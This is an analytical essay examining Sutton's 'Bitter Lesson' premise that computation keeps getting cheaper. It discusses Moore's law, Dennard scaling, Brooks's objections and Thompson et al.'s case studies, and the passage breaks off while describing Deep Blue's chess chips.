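# The Bitter Lesson and the Cost of Computing After Moore's Law

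## Sutton's claim about the falling cost of computation

*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence that Rich Sutton published on 13 March 2019. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel called the essay perhaps the most influential in the history of AI.

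"The Bitter Lesson" argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton means search, in which a program tries many possibilities and compares the results, and learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data or experience. Neither needs much built-in knowledge of the task. The rival approach is to program in what experts know, such as the sounds of a language or the value of a chess position. Sutton finds much the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers began by building in human knowledge, and search or learning with far more computation later outperformed their programs.

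Sutton attributes this pattern to Moore's law, "or rather its generalization", by which he means that a unit of computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's arithmetic) on a chip made at the lowest cost per transistor doubles about every two years. In Sutton's account, as computation got cheaper, methods that could use more of it improved without anyone having to understand chess more deeply. Critics, first among them the roboticist Rodney Brooks, replied that the chip trends behind the falling cost were ending.

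### The argument in steps

Sutton packs the argument into a few dense sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The performance of a general method keeps improving as the computation behind it grows. A method that relies on human knowledge gets a quick gain from that knowledge and then levels off.
2. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, and will go on falling.
3. So over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", far more computation becomes available to anyone working on AI.
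4. So general methods overtake the methods that rely on human knowledge, and in the end beat them by a large margin.
5. So researchers who care about the long run should work on general methods, even in years when the experts' tricks score better.

The first step in the argument is a claim about algorithms that Sutton had made before. According to the notes in Synced's *Research Talk Review* (2017), he said in a Toronto talk in October 2016 that a method is scalable to the extent that its performance is proportional to the computation it gets. The argument requires only that the general method keep improving with more computation after the other method has stopped. It does not require strict proportionality, which would be hard for any real method to achieve.

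The third step has a gap, because cheaper computation leads to more computation only if people keep spending about as much as before. Sutton does not mention budgets, but he seems to assume they stay roughly steady. If they do, and the computation a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a rate Sutton uses elsewhere, then "massively more" means about ten times as much after five years and a hundred times as much after ten. A tenfold increase over the length of a doctorate is large but not obviously enough to overturn a field, so much of the argument's force comes from growth over a decade or two.

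The word "ultimately" is a problem here. In rough notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen objected that it could mean 5, 20 or 100 years, and that it gives no guidance to someone choosing a method for the next five to ten years. That seems right, but the second step does give a rough indication of timing, since the wait gets longer if the cost of computation falls more slowly.

### A claim about price

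Sutton's qualification of "Moore's law" ("or rather its generalization") suggests that he means the price of computation, rather than the transistor counts that readers probably associate with the term. His earlier talks support this reading. The programme of a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico lists him as a speaker on 3 January 2015. In his slides for that talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, the heading "Moore's law" appears beside a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the words "Computer power per $1000 doubles every 18 months", with no mention of transistors. In the abstract of the 2016 Toronto talk, hosted by the Fields Institute, Sutton describes the longest trend in AI as one "towards cheaper computation". The same premise appears in *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), an account of a later talk published by Amii, the institute that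 Sutton advises.

Sutton uses the term "Moore's law" loosely. Synced's notes on the 2016 talk give the textbook definition, which concerns transistors. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton applies the 18-month doubling to computation per watt. He says a machine mind that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 watts in ten years, because ten years is "two orders of magnitude of Moore's Law". He seems to use the term for any steady exponential improvement in hardware. The essay's argument depends on the falling price of computation.

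Sutton writes that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available", but his argument doesn't support the word "inevitably". A price trend reflects what engineers, factories and buyers have done so far, and it can stop. He needs the trend to continue because the fifth step of his argument is advice about the future. A historian could accept all his cases and still reject the advice, because they think the fall in computing costs that decided those cases won't be repeated.

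Nielsen expected Moore's law to decline gradually and the bitter lesson to lose power along with it. But he also guessed that computation per unit cost would still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. A millionfold gain in thirty years is a doubling every 18 months, so his guess implied almost no decline.

Sutton has since been more cautious than the essay's "inevitably" suggests. He agreed with Patel's suggestion that the essay's point is that compute grows exponentially and researchers should want techniques that exploit this. A few minutes later he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", 70 years long, which need not hold for the next 70. They were discussing what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves, so he was not retracting his claim about chip prices.

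### Four quantities

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

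Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. These chips do the parallel arithmetic of neural networks faster and with less energy than a general processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra accelerator does up to 15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on very short, 4-bit numbers. Even at that speed, a single chip would need about a thousand years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training run took, so developers run thousands of them in parallel.

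Price-performance is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) charts it for GPUs in FLOP/s per dollar. Its inverse tracks the cost per unit of computation, which is the subject of Sutton's claim, as long as chips stay in use for about as long as before and electricity does not become a larger share of the total cost. These figures usually use the peak speed in the maker's specifications rather than the speed a real program reaches, and the purchase price of the chip without the server around it.

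People in this debate may mean at least four things by growth in computing power: growth in the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a chip, the computation a dollar buys, or the total computation one project uses. These can grow at very different rates. As an example, a hypothetical lab buys chips, buys chips again four years later, and runs each set for the same length of time. All prices are in constant dollars.

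| | First purchase | Four years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 50 billion | 200 billion | 4× |
| Speed per chip | 100 trillion FLOP/s | 600 trillion FLOP/s | 6× |
| Price per chip | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2× |
| Computation per dollar | 10 billion FLOP/s | 30 billion FLOP/s | 3× |
| Chips bought | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10× |
| Lab's spending | $10 million | $200 million | 20× |
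| Lab's total computation | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 60× |

The transistor count follows Moore's law exactly. Speed grows faster because the designers also made better use of the transistors. Computation per dollar grows more slowly than speed because the newer chip costs twice as much. The lab's total computation grows sixtyfold because computation per dollar triples and spending grows twentyfold.

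*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to measure the world's computing resources. It multiplies FLOP/s per dollar by the money invested in computing in a year, then multiplies the result by the fraction of those resources that goes to AI research.

If the chip maker charged $60,000 for the new chip instead of $20,000, a dollar would buy no more computation than it did four years earlier, even though the chip would still have four times the transistors and six times the speed. Sutton's second step would then be false in this example. The lab, with its $200 million, would still end up with twenty times the computation it had, but a rival whose budget stayed at $10 million would have no more than before.

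Real chips show the same spread. Tirumala and Wong (2024), of NVIDIA, report 80 billion transistors for the company's Hopper accelerators and 208 billion for the next generation, Blackwell. Most of that 2.6-fold rise came from using more silicon, because a Blackwell accelerator joins two large pieces of silicon with about twice Hopper's total area. In Epoch AI's comparison of NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, with its GB300, a Blackwell accelerator, the newer chip has roughly 200 times the performance at about 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

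The price of computation depends on more than engineering. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much computation per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, even though the TPU came out first. This is partly because NVIDIA's customers pay its profit margin, while Google designs its own chips and pays partners to manufacture them.

Total use of compute has outpaced improvements in price by even more. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models, the few with the most training compute at any time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

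In his reply to Sutton, Brooks cites computer architects on the slowing growth of computation "on a single chip", whereas Sutton's premise concerns computation per dollar. A faster chip at the same price makes computation cheaper, but growth in one measure can slow while growth in the other continues, so evidence about one does not settle a dispute about the other.

### What depends on the premise

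Sutton criticises most AI researchers for working as though the computation available to them were constant. If it were, he writes, "leveraging human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance". The researchers were therefore right given their assumption, but Sutton argues that the assumption was false.

The words "one of" leave room for other ways to improve, such as a better learning algorithm on the same hardware. Sutton favors better algorithms, and told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that "you need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. But if computation doesn't grow, there is little reason to prefer a method *because* it scales, and the essay loses most of its practical point.

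The argument here conflates total computation with its price, and the difference matters. The concession is about the total computation available to an AI system, while Sutton attributes growth in that total to a falling price. As the invented lab shows, the total can grow without a fall in price if somebody is willing to pay. Nielsen noticed this too. He expected many organisations to go from spending a few thousand dollars on training a network to spending many millions, and remarked that this is not strictly relevant to an argument about unit cost but helps the essay's case in practice.

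Later versions of the lesson tend to leave out the price of computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy paper, summarizes Sutton's essay as saying that breakthroughs have more often come from scaling up compute with simple algorithms that can use it. In his own recent 26-word restatement, as he recalled it for Sequoia Capital, Sutton advises focusing on methods that scale with computation and doesn't mention its cost. In this form, the lesson holds even if chip prices fall more slowly, as long as the computation is still available.

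The same policy paper reports that the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. If computation per dollar had doubled every 18 months throughout, a fixed budget would have bought about 400 times as much computation at the end as at the beginning. The remaining factor of more than 800,000 would have to come from other sources, including longer training runs and larger budgets.

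The computation used in AI can grow because computation gets cheaper or because budgets get bigger, and the difference matters. When the price falls, every lab gets more computation for the same money, even a university group whose budget hasn't grown. Growth from spending is limited to those who can raise the money, and it has to slow down once the bill becomes large compared with what investors, companies or governments can afford. How much of the growth so far came from each source, and if the price stops falling as fast as Sutton assumed, how long can spending keep general methods ahead?

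## The engineering argument that cheap computing was ending

The claim that computing would soon stop getting cheaper is based on the failure of Moore's law and of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors run faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant. Both rules held for decades, and people often used "Moore's law" to mean both. Dennard scaling failed first, around 2006, because of heat.

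### Dennard scaling

Whenever a transistor switches, it charges or discharges the wiring attached to it. The energy this takes is proportional to the wiring's capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt) and to the square of the voltage. Power is energy per second, so:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Frequency here is the number of times a transistor switches per second. Most transistors on a chip are idle at any moment, but that only multiplies the result by a constant fraction.

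Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the factor has typically been 1.4 per generation of chips. One generation then goes like this:

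1. A transistor's length and width each fall by a factor of 1.4. Its area falls by 1.4², or about 2, so twice as many transistors fit on the same silicon.
2. The wires get shorter, and capacitance falls by 1.4.
3. The voltage falls by 1.4, so the square of the voltage falls by about 2.
4. The transistor switches 1.4 times as fast.
5. The power of each transistor changes by (1/1.4) × (1/2) × 1.4, which is 1/2.

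The new chip has twice as many transistors, each drawing half the power, so its total power use stays the same. Each transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip does about 2.8 times as much switching per second on the same electricity. The National Research Council adds that the new chip cost no more than the old one. While this pattern lasted, there was little reason to doubt Sutton's premise that computing keeps getting cheaper.

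Dennard and colleagues checked the rule by building transistors at two sizes, one with an insulating layer five times thinner than the other's. The two behaved quite similarly electrically when the smaller one's results were plotted on scales divided by five. They concluded that no matter how many more circuits engineers put on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

Now suppose everything shrinks as before but the voltage stays the same. The power of each transistor is multiplied by (1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4, which is 1. Each transistor draws as much power as its larger predecessor did, and twice as many fit in the same space.

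| Change over one generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2× | 2× |
| Frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 1/2.8 | 1/1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/2 | unchanged |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | 2× |

After four generations at a fixed voltage, each square millimetre would give off sixteen times as much heat. The National Research Council puts the limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts, so designers have to lower the frequency or leave part of the chip idle. The energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.4 each generation, so the same power allows only 1.4 times as much switching.

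Gains in practice have been close to these numbers. A conference speaker told insideHPC that each new generation used to improve performance per watt by a factor of 2.8, but that the factor fell to about 1.3 after Dennard scaling ended. If a generation takes two years, a factor of 2.8 means a doubling every 16 months, and a factor of 1.4 a doubling about every four years. That's a severe slowdown, but energy efficiency still improves.

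### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate, the terminal that controls it, rises above a threshold. Below the threshold the current drops exponentially but never reaches zero. Engineers call the remaining current leakage. It occurs because electrons at any temperature have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over the barrier that stops the rest.

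When engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold voltage, or the transistor slows down. But lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases leakage roughly tenfold. Chips of the late 1980s ran at five volts, so engineers had plenty of room to reduce the voltage, but near one volt they had almost none left. A further cut would have saved power in the transistors that were switching but increased leakage in all the others.

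Dennard and colleagues had noticed the problem in 1974. They wrote that their transistors' behavior below the threshold voltage did not scale, and that anyone designing for room temperature had to accept this. They worried mostly about memory chips, which need low leakage. By December 2006, the chip designer Naffziger (2006) was counting leakage separately from switching in the power equation and telling other engineers that "scaling doesn't bail us out any more".

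The insulating layer under the gate also caused trouble. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a blog post from 2026, puts the layer's minimum thickness at about seven atoms, below which a significant current leaks through. In 2007 chip makers redesigned the gate and used new insulators such as hafnium oxide, which let transistors keep shrinking. So Moore's law continued for some years after most of the power savings from shrinking had ended.

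Designers had also made the heat problem worse than Dennard's rule implied. To run a single program as fast as possible, they raised clock speeds faster than better transistors alone allowed. The National Research Council compares Intel's i486 with its later Pentium 4, adjusting for the newer processor's better transistors. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast but used 23 times as much power, or about four times as much energy per instruction. Speeding up a single program takes a lot of energy for the computation gained, and this kind of progress was the first to slow when power became limited.

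### Moore's law and the cost of a transistor

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore explained that adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same piece of silicon and package. Past a certain point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

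According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore plotted, for earlier years, the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. He extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975, which meant a doubling every year. The cost per component had fallen at almost the same rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* (2005). In 1975, Moore changed the doubling time to two years.

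The number of transistors on a piece of silicon can rise without each one getting cheaper. A transistor's cost is the cost of the finished silicon divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process fits twice as many transistors on the same area and makes the silicon 50% more expensive, each transistor is 25% cheaper. If the silicon becomes twice as expensive, each transistor costs the same as before, although someone who only counted transistors would think Moore's law still held.

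Growth in the number of transistors on a chip has slowed. In September 2018 David Patterson, a computer architect who shared the 2017 Turing Award with John Hennessy, said the industry was "a factor of 15 behind" where Moore's law would have put it, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018). Hennessy and Patterson date the start of the slowdown to around 2000. If the count had doubled every two years from then until 2018, it would have grown 512-fold. A fifteenth of that is about 34-fold, or a doubling every three and a half years. Growth has also been slow in more recent chips, with the number of transistors per unit of area rising by a factor of only about 1.3 from NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators to its Blackwell ones.

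There is less evidence on cost per transistor. In slides for a talk, Hennessy (2020) says that improvement in cost per transistor is slowing, and that transistors now cost money even when nobody uses them. For decades they had been cheap enough to waste. This supports the claim that the cost is falling more slowly, but not that it has stopped falling.

### Brooks on the end of Moore's law

In *The End of Moore's Law* (2017), published two years before he replied to Sutton, Brooks gave a physical explanation of why chip features had to stop shrinking. He compared a digital signal to a pile of sand on a table. The circuit only has to register whether there is a pile, so engineers can keep halving it until one grain is left. Brooks thought chips had nearly reached that limit, because a feature 5 nanometres wide is only about 20 silicon atoms across, and below that size quantum effects begin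 to dominate.

Brooks is surely right that chip features can't keep halving once they are the size of atoms. His timing is less certain, because the names of manufacturing processes stopped matching any real length on the chip. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* dates this to around 2014 and calls the numbers in the names "marketing values". A process sold as "5 nanometres" may have features much wider than 20 atoms.

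The part of the essay that matters most for Sutton's argument is about the price of computing. Brooks reproduces a chart from the investor Steve Jurvetson of calculations per second per constant dollar since the 1940s. He agrees that the growth is still exponential, but he objects that the last two points are GPUs, while the earlier ones are ordinary processors. He calls the switch "a bit of a sleight of hand" because GPUs work well only on some problems.

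That's a fair complaint about computing in general, but it does little to weaken Sutton's argument. Sutton's premise is about calculations per dollar, and neural networks are among the problems that GPUs handle well, as Brooks himself says. So in 2017 Brooks accepted the trend that Sutton would later rely on, at least for this kind of computation.

Brooks was cheerful about the end of Moore's law because he expected "a golden new era of computer architecture" once ordinary processors stopped improving so fast. For decades, he explains, anyone who designed an unusual computer could expect ordinary processors to overtake it within a few years. This happened to the Lisp Machine, which Brooks had loved using at MIT and which was built for a programming language popular in AI. Sutton describes a similar pattern in AI research.

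### The reply to Sutton

Brooks published *A Better Lesson* on 19 March 2019, six days after Sutton's essay, and was much gloomier about hardware. He objects that people still build knowledge into the structure and training data of networks. His other objections concern chips and cost.

Brooks wrote that some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for "computation on a single chip" was moving from one year to twenty. He added that because Dennard scaling had ended, machines draw more power as they perform better. He said the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain, and concluded that many small robots could not even run trained networks, let alone train them. Architects were designing special chips to save power, but these lock the hardware to a particular network structure, so a new problem would need a new chip.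 Only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of the day, which Brooks called "not a sustainable model".

The gap between 2,500 watts and 20 watts is a factor of 125. Under Dennard scaling, which gave a 2.8-fold gain every two years, shrinking transistors would have closed a gap of that size in under ten years. With a 1.4-fold gain every two years, it takes nearly thirty. Sutton later forecast a hundredfold gain in ten years, which fits the first rate but is far too fast for the second. Better chip designs could make up the difference between the two rates.

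Still, a robot's power supply is a different problem from the price of computation. Running 2,500 watts of computers for an hour costs 25 cents if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The designer of a small robot has to worry much more about battery weight and heat than about that bill. A data centre can use a chip that no robot could carry, and Sutton's historical cases don't depend on the winning program fitting into a small machine.

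Brooks's affordability objection is about budgets rather than the price of a unit of computation. If very large companies pay for the computation, it is still available for general methods, but Sutton's advice becomes less useful to researchers who have no prospect of access to that computation.

### Where the twenty years came from

Brooks didn't name the architects who had reported a doubling time of twenty years, but the figure almost certainly comes from Hennessy and Patterson. According to IEEE Spectrum, Patterson told the 2018 conference that "single program performance only grew 3 percent" in the previous year, "so it's doubling every 20 years". (At exactly 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years.) The figure therefore extends one poor year's growth over two decades.

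Hennessy and Patterson charted the highest score each year on SPECint, a set of ordinary programs that includes a compiler, a file compressor and a program that plays Go. Hennessy reused the chart in his 2020 slides under a heading that specifies a single core, one of the several processors on a modern chip. In the best period, performance grew by 52% a year. Growth dropped to 23% after Dennard scaling ended, then to 12%, and finally to 3%.

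So the twenty-year figure describes how fast one general-purpose processor runs one ordinary program, although Brooks's wording implies that it covers all the computation on a chip. The one-year starting point also seems to come from a different source. Moore gave that doubling time in 1965 for the number of components, whereas performance in Hennessy and Patterson's chart doubled every 18 months at its fastest.

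The difference is large for AI. Suppose one chip has 100 units for doing arithmetic and its successor has 200 that run at the same speed. A program in which each step depends on the previous one runs no faster on the new chip. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, many of which the chip can do at the same time, so it may run nearly twice as fast. Brooks had made this distinction in 2017, when he wrote that putting several processors on a chip had preserved growth in operations per second, but that a simple program did not speed up to match.

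The figure also doesn't account for price. It shows the highest SPECint score each year whether the processor was cheap or expensive, so it can't refute a claim about computation per dollar.

Patterson told his audience that they would "have to wait a long time" if they just sat waiting for chips to get faster, and he named machine learning as the biggest opportunity for new kinds of chip, according to IEEE Spectrum. He expected designers to keep improving performance by other means, and he did not draw Brooks's conclusion either.

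The slowdown on ordinary programs weakens Sutton's argument in one respect. In the 1990s almost any program ran faster on next year's processor, whatever method it used. To get similar gains since then, a method has had to split its work into parts that run at the same time, and someone has had to build hardware that suits it. Sutton's advice to choose methods that scale with computation now has to mean methods that scale with parallel computation. Neural network learning does this very well, but a search in which each step depends on the last may not.

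### The same worry about energy

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, shared Brooks's concern about power. In 2018 he gave a keynote called "Intelligence Per Kilowatt-Hour" at the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to the blogger danieltakeshi, who summarised the talk, Welling said that deep learning was on an unsustainable path and had to become more efficient. He also expected AI to move out of data centres and into everyday devices such as hearing aids, where power is limited.

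Welling proposed removing parts of a trained network or storing its numbers with fewer bits, in the extreme case only one each. Both methods reduce the energy needed to run a learned system without reintroducing human knowledge of the task. Someone could therefore accept all of Welling's claims about energy and still agree with Sutton about learning.

In 2020, Hennessy made the hardware side of the case, listing the end of Dennard scaling, the slowdown in Moore's law and the difficulty of using many processors at once as changes arriving together, and calling power "the key constraint". These are good reasons to expect trouble for ordinary processors, but they don't settle the price of an operation on an accelerator.

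### From energy to price

Physics sets a minimum for the energy a computation uses. EEPower's *Running Out of Power for Data Centers* gives the theoretical minimum for switching one bit, known as the Landauer limit, as 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and estimates a practical minimum for a whole system at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit. The practical minimum is more than 3,000 times the theoretical one, and most of that gap comes from judgments about what engineers can build.

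An energy limit turns into a price limit only when energy makes up most of the cost. A hypothetical accelerator that costs $30,000, draws one kilowatt and runs for four years would use about $3,500 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of $33,500. A successor that sold for the same price, did twice the work and drew twice the power would be no more energy-efficient. Its total would be $37,000, but for twice the computation, so the cost per unit of computation would fall by 45%.

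Each time the manufacturer repeats this, the chip cost per unit halves, but the electricity for that unit still costs $3,500. The total cost of a unit could fall by a factor of nearly ten in all, and no further until energy efficiency improved. The actual minimum would be higher, because the owner also pays for cooling and for equipment to deliver the power. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that such costs would come to dominate the cost of the hardware if energy per operation did not fall as fast as performance rose, and said that power already limited performance per dollar in many computers.

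The equation for power can explain why clock speeds stalled and predict how much heat a chip of a given design will produce. It doesn't include the cost of the factory, the number of chips that cost is spread over, or the seller's profit. It is also based on the number of switches, and the number needed for an arithmetic operation depends on the chip's design and the number of bits in each number.

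## Historical case studies of computing power and who paid for it

Sutton's argument is partly a claim about history, and Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT, has tried to check it against records of real programs. According to the abstract of his talk in Argonne National Laboratory's *Microelectronics Colloquium*, which refers to the bitter lesson as "Sutton's conjecture", the talk gives examples of how applications inside and outside AI improve with computing power.

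*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) presents case studies from chess, Go, weather prediction, oil exploration and protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence). It concludes that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in each field, and finds that the computing power used grew by 38% to 145% a year.

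### The data and the regressions

For each field, Thompson and colleagues matched records of performance with records of computing power and fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Because of the logarithm, b is the gain in performance from ten times as much computing power. They also report R², the share of the variation in performance that the line reproduces. They treat R² as the share of the improvement that computing power explains.

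| Field | Gain from 10× computing power | R² | Growth in computing power per year | Data points for R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% | 104 |
| Weather (3 days ahead) | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 51% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% | 33 |

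For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, R² ranges from 73% to 92%.

Data quality varies a lot. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Manso Araujo, 2021), an undergraduate thesis that became part of the larger study, describes gathering the chess and Go records by hand from books, tournament reports and correspondence with programmers. For protein folding, about 200 papers yielded only five systems with usable figures on computing power. For oil, Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100%, which left BP. They also removed the time trend from BP's results, because drilling gets harder as the easy wells run out, so the 85% applies only to the variation that remained.

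Thompson and colleagues say the growth rates cover the years since 1990, but the chess and weather figures go back to the 1950s. The 145% for protein folding is very uncertain, because the standard error of the underlying slope is larger than the slope. Sutton's doubling every 18 months is growth of 59% a year. Computing power grew faster than that in Go and at BP, and more slowly in chess and weather prediction.

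### Equal gains from equal multiples

In chess, a player rated 242 Elo points above an opponent is expected to win about 80% of their games. According to the regression, a program gains 100 points for every 2.6-fold increase in computing power. If computation per dollar doubles every 18 months, a team with a fixed budget gains 100 points about every two years. If it doubles every four years, the same gain takes five and a half years. If the price of computation stops falling, each further 100 points multiplies the team's computing bill by 2.6, so a gain of 500 points multiplies it by about 119.

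This is why Thompson and colleagues stress that steady progress needs exponential growth in computing power. In chess, the finding depends partly on the Elo rating scale, which is logarithmic. Ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by four, since every 400 points multiplies them by ten. Progress looks much less discouraging when measured by those odds than by rating points. Weather forecast error is measured in degrees, which are not logarithmic, and ten times the computing power reduces it by a third of a degree. The US weather agency, NOAA, cut its average error for three-day forecasts from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while its computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

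### Whether computing power caused the improvement

Any two quantities that rise steadily for fifty years will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. In the weather data, the calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so a line based on the year would probably have fitted the forecast errors almost as well as one based on computing power. Satellites and forecasting methods also improved over those decades, and the regression cannot separate their effects from those of faster computers.

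Thompson and colleagues tested for this by checking whether performance rose more than usual when computing power rose more than usual from one data point to the next. The results are much weaker. In chess, the gain from ten times the computing power falls from 242 points to 93, and R² falls to 3%. That test uses 82 observations instead of 31, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The Go result weakens less, with a gain of 209 points and an R² of 24%. In weather prediction, only the three-day forecasts show a statistically significant effect. Thompson and colleagues reply that this test is unusually demanding, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. That's fair, but it means the statistics can't settle the question.

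Thompson and his coauthors mostly rely on experiments that people in these fields had already done. NOAA, for example, can take a forecast that it has to finish in one hour, let it run for two, and see whether it gets better. If it does, the agency has a case for buying a computer twice as fast. Thompson adds in a Q&A with MIT News that forecasts improved sharply when NOAA installed bigger machines. This is good evidence that more computing power improves forecasts, but it doesn't show that computing power produced 94% of the improvement since the 1970s.

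Thompson and colleagues also argue that nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers unless the computers worked, but the spending shows only that the buyers believed they did.

A harder problem is that the software changed along with the hardware. Thompson told MIT News that people in these fields keep redesigning their algorithms to exploit faster computers. Suppose an old chess program gains 50 points when moved to a machine ten times as fast. A redesigned program plays no better than the old one on the slow machine, but gains 250 points when moved to the fast one. The regression would attribute all 250 points to computing power, even though the faster machine would have added only 50 without the redesign.

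Most of the historical gain in protein folding seems to have required new methods, such as the neural networks of DeepMind's AlphaFold, as well as more computation. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues report an experiment by the Rosetta@home project, which gave the same program more computation and changed nothing else. For the hardest proteins, the gain from ten times the computation was 0.3 points out of 100 according to their regression table, or 3% according to their text. Either figure is well below the 6.7 points in the historical data, which cover the same kind of problem.

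Software also mattered more in chess than an R² of 88% suggests. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz processor from 1994. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a similar result for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. A hardware bug slowed one of its chips to about the search speed of a commercial program on a personal computer, yet the chip won all ten games it played against two of the best such programs. Because the speeds were similar, the chip's advantage must have come from what it did with each position.

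Sutton could accept most of this, since he favors new algorithms as long as they scale with computation.

Thompson and colleagues picked fields where people already spent heavily on computers, so the study can't show how common this dependence on computing power is. Two of those fields also fit Sutton's theory badly. Weather models and the seismic models that oil companies use rely heavily on human knowledge, in the form of equations from physics, and they kept improving for decades as computing power grew, whereas Sutton says such methods level off. The study supports his claim that computation matters, but it doesn't compare general methods with knowledge-based ones, and weather forecasting suggests that both can benefit from more computing power.

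### Cheaper computation or larger budgets

To work out who paid for the growth in computing power, Thompson and colleagues needed the price of computation in each year. They tried price indexes from central banks and Wikipedia, but none came close to matching the known costs of machines. So they estimated prices from what chess and Go systems had cost. They had too few records to do the same for the other three fields.

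They report that the cost of computation fell by about 48% a year in chess, which they consider consistent with Moore's law, and by 117% a year in Go, perhaps because programmers switched to GPUs. No price can fall by 117%, so these are presumably growth rates for computation per dollar. Dividing the growth in computing power by the growth in computation per dollar gives the implied change in spending:

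| | Computing power per year | Computation per dollar per year | Implied spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | +38% | +48% | −7% |
| Go | +95% | +117% | −10% |

By these averages, cheaper computation accounted for all the growth in computing power, and the typical system got slightly cheaper each year. This is surprising because Thompson and colleagues also write that designers "paid handsomely" to increase computing power faster than hardware improved.

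Spending on chess and Go systems came in bursts, so larger budgets paid for the most famous results even though cheaper computation could explain the long-run trend. The cost of chess systems rose until Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell. In Go, costs jumped in 2008, when the team behind the program MoGo combined a new search method with time on supercomputers. They peaked again in 2016 with AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

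The split is rough because the price estimates come from the same machines whose budgets they are supposed to explain, and the growth rates may cover different years. Custom chips also make the split less clear, because they can make each operation very cheap for a company that has already paid a team to design them.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Sutton's account of computer chess mentions "special hardware." Deep Blue's chess chips supplied most of its computing power, according to Hsu, who designed them. The machine had 480 of these chips, with each of its 30 ordinary IBM processors controlling 16. Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. An ordinary processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so one chip, using about one watt, did the work of a computer running 100 billion instructions a second. The whole machine sustained 200 million positions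 a second.

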